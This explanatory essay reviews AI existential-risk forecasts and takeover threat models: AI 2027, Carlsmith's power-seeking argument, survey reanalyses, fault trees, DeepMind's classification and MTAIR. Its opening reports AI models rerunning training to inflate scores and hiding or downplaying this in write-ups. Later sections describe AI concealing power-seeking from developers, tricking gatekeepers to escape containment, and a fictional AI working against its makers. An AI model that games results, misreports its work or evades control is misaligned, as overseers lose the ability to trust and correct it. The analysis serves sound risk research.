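Owen and Bye saw the statistical tricks in practice. Both of their models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and the models' reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. METR found more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had previously tested. The scenario's explanation, that training rewards whatever looks good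 to the grader, also agrees with what Højmark and colleagues found in o3.

There is much less evidence for Agent-4's behaviour. Its individual copies don't mind being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself and gain influence. Something similar happened when some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ruined their own runs to help the others. However, those agents shared the aim of passing a test, whereas Agent-4 deliberately works against its makers and designs a successor to serve its own ends.

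That plot depends partly on people being unable to read the models' reasoning, which can already be checked. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's models reason in streams of numbers from March 2027, so researchers lose their best means of noticing a plan. In mid-2026, investigators could still read the Hugging Face agents' reasoning as text. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English, their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

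### Who paid attention

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, by the writers' own count, and 166,000 watched the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview two of them. Team members spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. A YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. In the week of its release, a newspaper column, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), called AI 2027 "a detailed fictional scenario". Within two weeks, Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed it on a podcast for a legal and national security audience (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat.

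Most of the documented exercises took place before AI 2027 was published. About 25 tabletop games, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, helped shape the plot. Since publication, AI Digest has run annual forecasting surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as a way to track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'".

The attention *AI 2027* drew does not show that it changed policy. In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI research. It addresses the danger at the centre of the scenario, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 1*, presents the letter as partly a response to the attack on Hugging Face. Showing influence would require more specific evidence, such as signatories naming the scenario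 as their reason or draft laws citing it.

### Whether catastrophe stories distract people

Some critics worry less about the accuracy of such stories than about talk of extinction drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated various outcomes of AI.

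The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they read. The second experiment gave some sign of distraction, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

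This is good evidence against a strong distraction effect on opinion, at least from headlines. But the experiments took place in the first half of 2024, before *AI 2027* was published, and a long story might affect readers differently than headlines do.

Opinion is also a poor guide to where money and effort go. A respondent can rate both extinction and bias as very serious, but a foundation has a limited budget, and a researcher who spends a year on rogue AI cannot spend that year on discrimination. The few people who make such choices may also respond to a vivid story quite differently from survey volunteers. Funders might therefore neglect present harms while the public remains worried about them, or alarm about catastrophe could bring in new money and leave existing work untouched. To find out, researchers would have to track grants, hiring and legislative time before and after a burst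 of attention.

Greater concern doesn't necessarily lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

### Persuasion and scoring

titotal's strongest objection was to the packaging. A gripping story came with graphs and simulations, so a casual reader could easily think the dates better founded than they were, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on them. The conjunction fallacy adds to the problem, since each extra detail can make the story more convincing while making it less probable.

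Defenders answer that detail also exposes the writers to being wrong. A commenter on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, who had helped with the project, argued that few works for a general audience try so hard to be compelling only if their claims are true. The grading supports this defence. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a result that showed the world moving more slowly than their story and explained what it meant for their dates, which they would not have had to do if they had warned only that AI might end badly one day.

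But the score depends on which version of the prediction is used. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress in 2025 was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, and 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the website predicted. That curve contained an error. Readers had been looking at it for months, and titotal had questioned it in June 2025.

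The early scores are also weak evidence about the feedback loop. Predictions for 2025 mostly extended trends, and other forecasters made similar ones. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were also too optimistic, expecting a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. A forecaster who expected steady progress and no explosion could have scored about as well as Kokotajlo and colleagues. The defence is therefore sound for the first two years of the story, but the third year is the one that alarmed readers, and nobody can score it yet. If a superhuman coder arrives late, that will show only that the dates were wrong. The feedback loop itself will have failed if a company fully automates its coding and its research multiplier then stays near 2.

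## Power-seeking AI: multiplying the steps of one argument

Four years before *AI 2027* told a dated story, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assigned probabilities to the steps of a more general argument. Carlsmith, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate how likely humanity was to permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. His argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. It doesn't need an explosive feedback loop or a single AI that dominates the world.

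### Six conditional premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they model the world well enough to predict what they could gain from having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate, if all earlier premises hold | Chance that this and all earlier premises hold |
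|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
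| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. For example, the 40% for premise 5 is the chance that AI takes power from humanity in a world that already has APS systems and strong reasons to use them, where safe versions are much harder to build and deployed systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's estimate of that chance without these assumptions is 5.4%.

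Carlsmith explains what could make each premise false. Premise 2 would fail if collections of narrow, specialised systems could do most of the work. For premise 3, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but is much less sure about one that only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing might expose many of the remaining problems before deployment. Premise 4 requires people to have ignored or mishandled earlier, smaller failures. For premise 5, Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the defeat of humanity, but he also thinks a world that had reached that point would be in serious trouble.

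In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% without publishing new estimates for the premises, which makes the new total much less informative than the old one. Several different changes to the premises could have doubled the old total. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% gives 10.3%, and raising premises 3 and 5 to 57% each gives 10.4%. The first change would mean he had become more pessimistic only about building safe systems, while the second would mean he had also become more pessimistic about recovering from a failure. These two changes would call for different precautions.

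The passage of time matters too. Anyone who now considers premise 1 certain, and keeps the other five estimates, gets 7.9% instead of 5.1%.

### Whether many steps push the answer down

A common objection is that cutting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three ways it could happen.

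When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully assume that the earlier ones are true. Suppose three steps all depend on whether AI turns out to be hard to control, and that the odds of this are even. If it is hard to control, each step has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has a 68% chance. After both, the third has a 76% chance. The correct answer is therefore 0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76, or about 26%, roughly twice the first estimate.

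The number of steps may also affect the result by itself, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives any step a probability above 90% will give a six-step argument at most 53% and a twelve-step argument at most 28%, even if every premise is true.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. However, it is a lower bound only if his six probabilities are not too high.

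Carlsmith replies that an argument with few steps has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He tried to check his numbers by restating the argument with fewer premises and by estimating the chance that things go well instead of badly. But he was already used to thinking in six steps and doubted that these checks removed much bias.

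A survey in Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides a rough test of this objection. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk a modified version of Carlsmith's questions. The survey assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence, set no deadline and excluded catastrophes that a person had ordered an AI to cause. The average answers to the separate steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate of the overall risk was 23.2%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least partly expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimates are higher, as the objection predicts, but the gap is modest, and some of it may come from routes to catastrophe that the separate steps leave out.

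### What explicit steps are good for

The best defence of Carlsmith's method is that it shows where people disagree. If Bates had asked only for an overall figure, the survey would have shown that the experts were more worried but not why. On most steps the experts' answers were close to those of the full group. By far the largest disagreement was over whether a misbehaving AI could go on to take power from all of humanity, which the full group put at 57% and the experts at 75.9%. Putting the experts' figure for this step into the full group's calculation raises the result from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6%, so Bates goes too far in attributing almost all of the difference in the totals to this step.

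Separating the steps also makes it easier to see which premise a piece of evidence bears on. For example, the experiments in which Højmark and colleagues found a model pursuing its grader's approval are relevant to premise 3 but provide almost no evidence about premise 5. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses this separation to match Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, such as the claim that AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

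Breaking the argument into steps helped Carlsmith find a weak point in his own reasoning. In a later essay, he writes that some of his earlier work was too vague about why a wide range of goals should lead an AI to seek power. An AI with some reason to seek power will do so only if it prefers the attempt to its best alternative. That depends on how satisfied it would be without the extra power, how much it wants what the power would bring, how strongly it objects to the necessary steps (such as lying), and how much it fears failing. An employee deciding whether to steal from a company faces the same considerations.

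Carlsmith expects developers to build AI systems that can plan and that care about results, because such systems are useful. He is less sure that seeking power would be the systems' best option, except for an AI strong enough to take over easily in many different ways. Such an AI would have little to fear from failure and could choose a method it didn't object to. So the estimates for premises 3 and 4 depend partly on how powerful the first dangerous systems are compared with everyone else, which isn't part of either premise.

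The numbers may still be inaccurate. Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for a real forecasting contest and that the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", a kind of prediction that usually turns out wrong. He also notes that the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

### Replacing single estimates with distributions

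Bates objected instead that a single number for each step hides how unsure people are about it. Bates's essay, posted in 2022 under the username Froolow, later won a third prize in a contest for arguments that might change Open Philanthropy's views on AI. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Jason Schukraft cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

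An example shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a catastrophe needs two unrelated steps, each with either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. Nobody knows which, and both values are equally likely. This gives four equally likely pairs of probabilities.

| Chance of first step | Chance of second step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
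| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the last column is 25%, the same as multiplying two estimates of 50%, but the median is 9%. One low probability makes the product low however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100%. More steps widen the relative gap between the mean and the median. With six steps of this kind, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%.

Bates applied this idea to the survey, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. For each question, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the headline figure.

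The calculation supports a low median but not 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. That figure is a geometric mean, which very small values pull down sharply. If we don't know which of the four cases in the table is real, the probability of catastrophe is 25%, because that is how often it would occur if the situation were repeated many times. By the same reasoning, the right summary of Bates's results is the ordinary mean, which was 9.65%. If 5% of the results give a risk of at least 50%, those results alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability, so 1.6% is too low. Bates accepts that people could reasonably choose another average and considers the spread of results more important than any one figure.

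The drop from 18.7% to 9.65% also came from the choice of average, not from adding uncertainty. The survey averages that multiply to 18.7% were calculated from odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. Ordinary means of the same answers multiply to about 9.65%. Adding uncertainty around these means doesn't change the result when the steps are unrelated, because the mean of the products then equals the product of the means, as in the small example.

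Readers of the essay also pointed out that picking each answer separately mixes up people with different views. Suppose half of the respondents are optimists who put each of six steps at 20%, and the other half are pessimists who put each step at 90%. The optimists' overall risk is close to zero and the pessimists' is 53%, for a mean of about 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of 2.8%, although no respondent's own answers imply a risk near that. When Bates kept each real respondent's answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3%, close to the figure the analysis was supposed to correct.

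The essay is more convincing about how to use such an estimate. A 10% risk that everyone agrees on differs from a 10% average of many low risks and a few very high ones. In the second case, it is very valuable to find out whether the risk is low or high before paying for expensive precautions. Bates suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, because the answer best separates the high-risk results from the low-risk ones. However, the spread reflects which questions 42 self-selected people disagree about, and the true range of possibilities could be narrower or much wider.

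### Adding a second route

Carlsmith's premises form a single chain. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a tree in which two branches end in extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Its four probabilities are:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people;
- p₂, that AI then takes over the important decisions and people can no longer interfere;
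- p₃, that the AI's goals at that point conflict with human flourishing;
- p₄, that an AI whose goals were good at the takeover fails to correct them when circumstances change or its earlier understanding proves mistaken.

The total risk is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Carlsmith's premises largely leave out the second route, in which no AI has to seize anything. Growiec and Prettner expect that people may hand over decisions voluntarily, because companies that keep slow humans in charge will lose to those that don't. The AI might serve people well for years while rapid growth produces some pollutant whose dangers nobody has recognised. If the AI then refuses to change course, the result is as bad as if its goals had been wrong from the start.

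If each of the formula's four probabilities is 50%, transformative AI arrives in 800 of 1,600 equally likely futures and takes over in 400. In 200 of those 400, its goals are bad from the start. In the other 200, its goals are good at first, but in 100 of these it later fails to correct them. Catastrophe therefore occurs in 200 + 100 = 300 futures, or 18.75%.

The two numbers can be added because no future is in both groups. At the moment of takeover, the AI's goals are either bad or good, and the factor (1 − p₃) limits the second route to futures where they are good. Without that factor, the sum would be 25%, because it would double-count futures in which an AI has bad goals and would also be unable to correct them.

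The tree also shows how much a precaution would achieve. If better research halved the chance of bad initial goals, to 25%, the first route would shrink from 200 futures to 100. But 300 takeovers would now begin well, and half of those would go wrong later, so the total would fall only from 300 to 250. Halving the chance of a takeover would cut the total to 150, because both routes pass through that step.

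Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they chose numbers that reproduce the overall risks that well-known people have stated publicly. They warn readers not to attribute the separate numbers to those people. Setting all four to 50% gives about the 20% associated with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A very different set gives almost the same total: transformative AI is certain, takeover and bad initial goals each have a 30% chance, and failure to correct has a 50% chance. Two people who both say 20% could therefore disagree about every step. With four adjustable numbers, the formula can match any total, so reproducing these public estimates is no evidence that the tree is right.

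The tree assigns no existential risk to futures in which AI doesn't take over, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. It also simplifies by treating catastrophe as certain after a takeover by an AI with bad goals. Growiec and Prettner use the model mainly to estimate how much a society should pay to reduce the risk, and conclude that even a low probability justifies large spending on safety.

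### Starting from survival

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reverse the question in "AI Survival Stories". According to Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who wrote a reply, they start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what could prevent it. They describe four ways of surviving:

- a technical plateau, where some limit stops AI from becoming powerful enough;
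- a cultural plateau, where people ban the dangerous research;
- alignment, where powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity;
- perfect safety, where people can reliably stop any AI that would.

Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each one works, given that those before it have failed, then

P(catastrophe) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

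With invented probabilities of 10% for a technical plateau, 20% for a cultural one, 40% for alignment and 30% for perfect safety, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 30%.

The mathematics is the same as Carlsmith's, since humanity also survives in his scenario if any one of his premises is false. But people who are confident of survival must now say what they are relying on, which Vredenburgh counts as an advantage. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, for example, must give the four stories an average chance of roughly 53% each, given that the previous ones have failed. That is a high probability to assign to a worldwide ban or a safety system that never fails.

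The reversal doesn't remove the problem of multiplying many steps. A person who gives every story at least a 10% chance, to be open-minded, cannot get a risk above 66%. But this estimate is too high if it leaves out a way to survive, whereas Carlsmith's is too low if a route to catastrophe is missing.

Vredenburgh's main objection is that one of the survival stories, a technical plateau, may not guarantee survival. In the model, a plateau ends the danger because AI never becomes capable enough to defeat humanity. But even after a plateau, people would go on using existing AI in banks, governments and armies. Harms from those systems could build up and weaken institutions until a shock made them collapse (an accumulative risk).

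Suppose that, in the invented example, a technical plateau still leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe from accumulated harm. If the chance of a plateau is 10%, this adds two percentage points (0.1 × 0.2) to the original model's estimate, raising the risk from 30% to 32%. If the chance of a plateau is 50%, it adds ten points, raising the risk from 17% to 27%. So the objection matters most to people who feel safe because they expect AI progress to stall. It also applies to Growiec and Prettner, who assign no AI risk to the branch of their tree where transformative AI never arrives.

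The cultural plateau has a related problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees about sudden catastrophes but doubts that accidents would give enough warning of accumulated harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could cover shortages by borrowing from one another, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules even as the system became more fragile. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well institutions would withstand shocks from AI, as central banks now do with finance. To distinguish sudden from accumulated harm, the model would need two estimates for each survival story, and nobody yet has good evidence for the four numbers it already needs.

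## Maps that place many takeover scenarios in one model

Carlsmith's argument and the survival stories each need only a few probabilities. Other researchers have mapped many takeover scenarios together, and most of them started with the connections and left the probabilities for later.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one family of scenarios. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. It becomes a superintelligence, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. AND connections at the top of the tree require six conditions to hold together:

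1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Blocking any one of the six prevents this kind of catastrophe. Lower in the tree, most connections are OR, so blocking one route may leave others open.

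In the containment branch, the two layers of defence are limits on self-improvement and restraints on any resulting superintelligence. The limits can fail slowly, or too quickly for people to step in. In either case, the AI may get past them through more hardware, faster hardware or better software, which makes six routes in all. The restraints fail if the developers never install them or if the AI escapes them, for example by tricking a gatekeeper.

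Safety measures appear as separate boxes, with arrows to the events they could make less likely. Boards that review risky research can require developers to install restraints. Confining the AI, for example by designing it only to answer questions, makes escape harder, as does having other AIs police it. Enhancing human abilities helps only against slow self-improvement. No arrow in this branch leads to fast self-improvement, although Barrett and Baum call their choice of arrows illustrative.

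Their description of the branch is also ambiguous. They write that containment fails if either the limits or the restraints fail, but then explain this as an AI becoming superintelligent and not being restrained, which requires both to fail. If each layer has an independent 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time under the first reading and 25% under the second. The second reading fits their definition of containment better, because a superintelligence that is still restrained has not come to dominate anyone.

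Elsewhere in their model, Barrett and Baum deliberately left open how the parts combine. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before self-improvement starts: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later correction, and anything else that might work. One of these might be enough, or the AI might need all four. They marked such places "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility its own probability. The model contains no numbers, but if each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of an unsafe AI would be about 6% if one measure is enough and 94% if all four are needed. Refining the four failure rates would therefore achieve little until somebody settled how the measures combine.

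### Comparing the stories

Barrett and Baum's tree does not cover some later scenarios. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published "What failure looks like". In the first of its two parts, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems trained on things that are easy to measure, such as reported crime instead of actual crime. The measurements look good while people gradually lose influence over the future. There is no moment of takeover, and humanity may survive. This scenario falls outside the tree because the tree requires a superintelligence that dominates the world, and because Barrett and Baum assume that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe.

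In part two, AI systems pick up goals during training that lead them to seek influence. They behave well while they are weak. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, and people cannot regain control.

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven takeover stories. For each, they asked whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many end up in control, and whether the misalignment is outer (the wrong training objective) or inner (a different objective learned in training). The table shows Christiano's two parts and two other stories.

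| Story | Growth in abilities | AIs in control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| What failure looks like, part one | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part two | Gradual | Many | Inner |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer |

"Brain in a box" is the classic story, in which a single system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and seizes control. In researcher Andrew Critch's "production web", AI systems trained to maximise output come to run whole industries and eventually use up the drinking water and oxygen that people need.

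Part one and the production web have the same answers in the table, but people may survive the first and almost certainly die in the second. The scenarios differ in how far the measure being pursued is from what people want. Reported crime is a flawed measure of something people want, while raw output does not measure what they want at all. Clarke and Martin therefore expected the production web to cause worse accidents along the way, so they had to assume stronger commercial pressure to explain why nobody stopped it.

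In a follow-up, Clarke and Martin found the same trade-off across fast and slow stories. A fast story depends on AI gaining power before anyone can respond, while a slow one needs a reason why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years despite warnings. Evidence of gradual AI progress therefore makes the behaviour of companies and governments much more important, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. Clarke and Martin also noticed that all seven stories assume highly capable, general AI that can carry out long-term plans. Carlsmith has said that his argument was meant to cover nearly all of them, provided the AI systems end up seeking power.

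### A survey with similar medians

In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios were a rapid takeover by one hostile AI, the two parts of "What failure looks like", a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

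Respondents disagreed about how likely each of the five scenarios was, even though these figures are similar. 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

This could happen if, for example, six people each gave 50% to a different one of the six options and 10% to each of the others. Every option would then have a median of 10%, even though each person had a clear favourite and no two people agreed. The medians would add up to only 60%; unlike means, medians need not sum to 100%. The real respondents were less sure of themselves, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (certain).

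Overlap between the scenarios makes the answers harder to interpret. To avoid double counting, the survey's instructions excluded from part one any case in which part two or the rapid takeover also occurred. A respondent could therefore give a low figure for part one either because they thought gradual loss of influence was unlikely or because they thought it was often the first stage of something worse. Some respondents also used "other" for variations on the listed scenarios, so the 20% includes more than unmodelled pathways.

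Shares of a fixed total are also hard to interpret. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the rapid takeover since entering the field. They may have come to doubt that scenario, or they may only have learned about others that deserved some of the probability. And since everyone had to assume a catastrophe, a respondent who put the overall risk at 1% could give the same answers as one who put it at 50%.

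*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a larger survey, conducted in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks separately instead of using fixed shares. According to the research team's summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, a far lower bar than in 2020. The ratings barely constrain the overall chance of catastrophe, which also depends on how the risks are related. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together.

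### DeepMind's two-way classification

DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed the literature in 2022 to look for agreement. It sorted well-known threat models by what goes wrong technically and by how that leads to existential catastrophe. *Clarifying AI X-risk* summarises the review.

The technical cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. The team counted a case as specification gaming if the training feedback rewarded anything that a competent, well-motivated AI would not have chosen. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions, as in Shah's example. Catastrophe then results either from a misaligned system that seeks power or from complicated interactions between many systems that society depends on and cannot easily switch off.

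The team put five threat models, by Carlsmith, Christiano (part two), Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo and Shah, in the same group, in which both technical causes lead to power-seeking. It concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. It also found that none of the models it reviewed had goal misgeneralization leading to catastrophe through interacting systems.

The agreement is real, but the method produced some of it. The team chose popular writings in which the main danger is technical. This excluded war and misuse, which respondents to the 2020 survey had given a combined average of about 26%. The categories are also loose. The team admits that, under its definition, a failure counts as specification gaming if just one example among a huge number was badly rewarded. Classifying scenarios also requires judgement. Clarke and Martin stressed that part two of Christiano's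 story involves many AIs, while the DeepMind team placed it under power-seeking because the team expected every realistic scenario to involve many AIs.

The team then asked its own members how a misaligned AI would most probably cause an existential catastrophe, if one ever did. Their consensus has four main steps:

1. Developers scale up current methods, including training on human feedback, and reach AGI without many more fundamental breakthroughs.
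2. Flawed feedback and, slightly more, goal misgeneralization produce a system that plans towards a goal nobody intended.
3. The system seeks power and hides this from its developers.
4. Researchers cannot understand its inner workings well enough to catch it, and important people fail to grasp the warning signs.

The consensus describes the most likely route and leaves open how likely the catastrophe is.

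A map like this should show which experiments matter to many scenarios. For instance, Højmark and colleagues found that a model learned to pursue its grader's approval, and this finding bears on all five threat models in the shared group. But DeepMind notes that those five would still hold if one of the two technical causes were absent. An experiment that ruled out specification gaming would therefore refute none of them, so the shared position is harder to test than it looks.

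In a later note on the summary, one team member still endorses the classification and the consensus, and uses them in talks, but is less sure about the third step, particularly whether language models will become goal-directed enough to deceive their developers in this way. The team member also suggests adding a threat model, "Deep Deceptiveness", in which honesty is hard to separate from general ability. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), a collection of the team's posts, has since gained a post on evaluating and monitoring AI for scheming. That post addresses the third step, although the collection doesn't show that the map prompted the work.

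### MTAIR: from a map towards numbers

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Shah drew a diagram of the main disputed claims about AI risk. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to extend the diagram and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises the result, which centres on high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI at human level.

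| Part of the map | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Progress in hardware, AI and neuroscience; the race to build such AI; analogies such as human evolution |
| Middle modules | Routes to such AI; how suddenly its abilities grow; whether training produces systems with objectives of their own; whether safety research works |
| Outputs | Domination by one misaligned project or coalition; loss of control to many AI systems |

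As in a Bayesian network, the arrows show which estimates depend on which, but they need not stand for causes.

One module estimates whether an AI project could come to dominate the world through growth alone. It compares the project's lead over its rivals with the time it would need to reach half of world output. As an invented example, suppose a project starts with a hundredth of the output of everyone else combined, and this ratio doubles every month. The project would reach half of world output in about seven months, so a one-year lead would be enough. The team treated half of world output as an upper limit on what domination requires, since people have taken over countries with far fewer resources.

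The map also shows, as the 2020 survey could not, how scenarios share causes and exclude one another. A failure to align the AI contributes to both outputs, but most loss-of-control scenarios also require that nobody has come to dominate. Suppose the chance of misaligned AI is 40%, the chance that one project then dominates is 30%, and half of the remaining cases end in loss of control. Domination contributes 12% and loss of control 14%, for a total of 26%. If the chance of domination rises to 50%, the two figures become 20% and 10%. Domination's contribution rises by eight points but the total rises by only four, because half of the added domination cases would otherwise have ended in loss of control. The team considered its own logic too binary, and the map leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control.

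The team planned to fill the map with real numbers by asking experts for probabilities and drawing values at random from their answers, as Bates did. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* reports that experts did not agree on what the terms meant, so two people asked whether "mesa-optimizers" will emerge might be answering different questions. The team therefore began by designing a task in which experts sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. At that stage it had tried the task only internally, and it was unsure whether the eventual numbers would be more valuable than the map itself.

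By the 2022 report, the software, Analytica, could accept probabilities, and the numerical demonstrations drew on Carlsmith's argument. One MTAIR demonstration, reproduced in the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, weighed his premises against estimates based on outside comparisons. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also built his steps into an Analytica model. These examples show that the software can handle uncertainty, but they start from an argument whose steps already had probabilities and leave most of the larger map without any.

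### AMTAIR: extracting maps with language models

Turning a long argument into a network can take an expert days. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do this. A model first lists the claims in a text and identifies which claims influence others. A person can check this structure before the system writes a question for each probability the network needs and looks for the answers in the text.

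Many texts don't contain the answers. The design then uses the estimate that requires the fewest assumptions, which is 50% for a yes-or-no claim with no other information. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but 50% could be far too high or too low for a claim like "the survivors never rebuild", and a reader might mistake it for the original writer's opinion.

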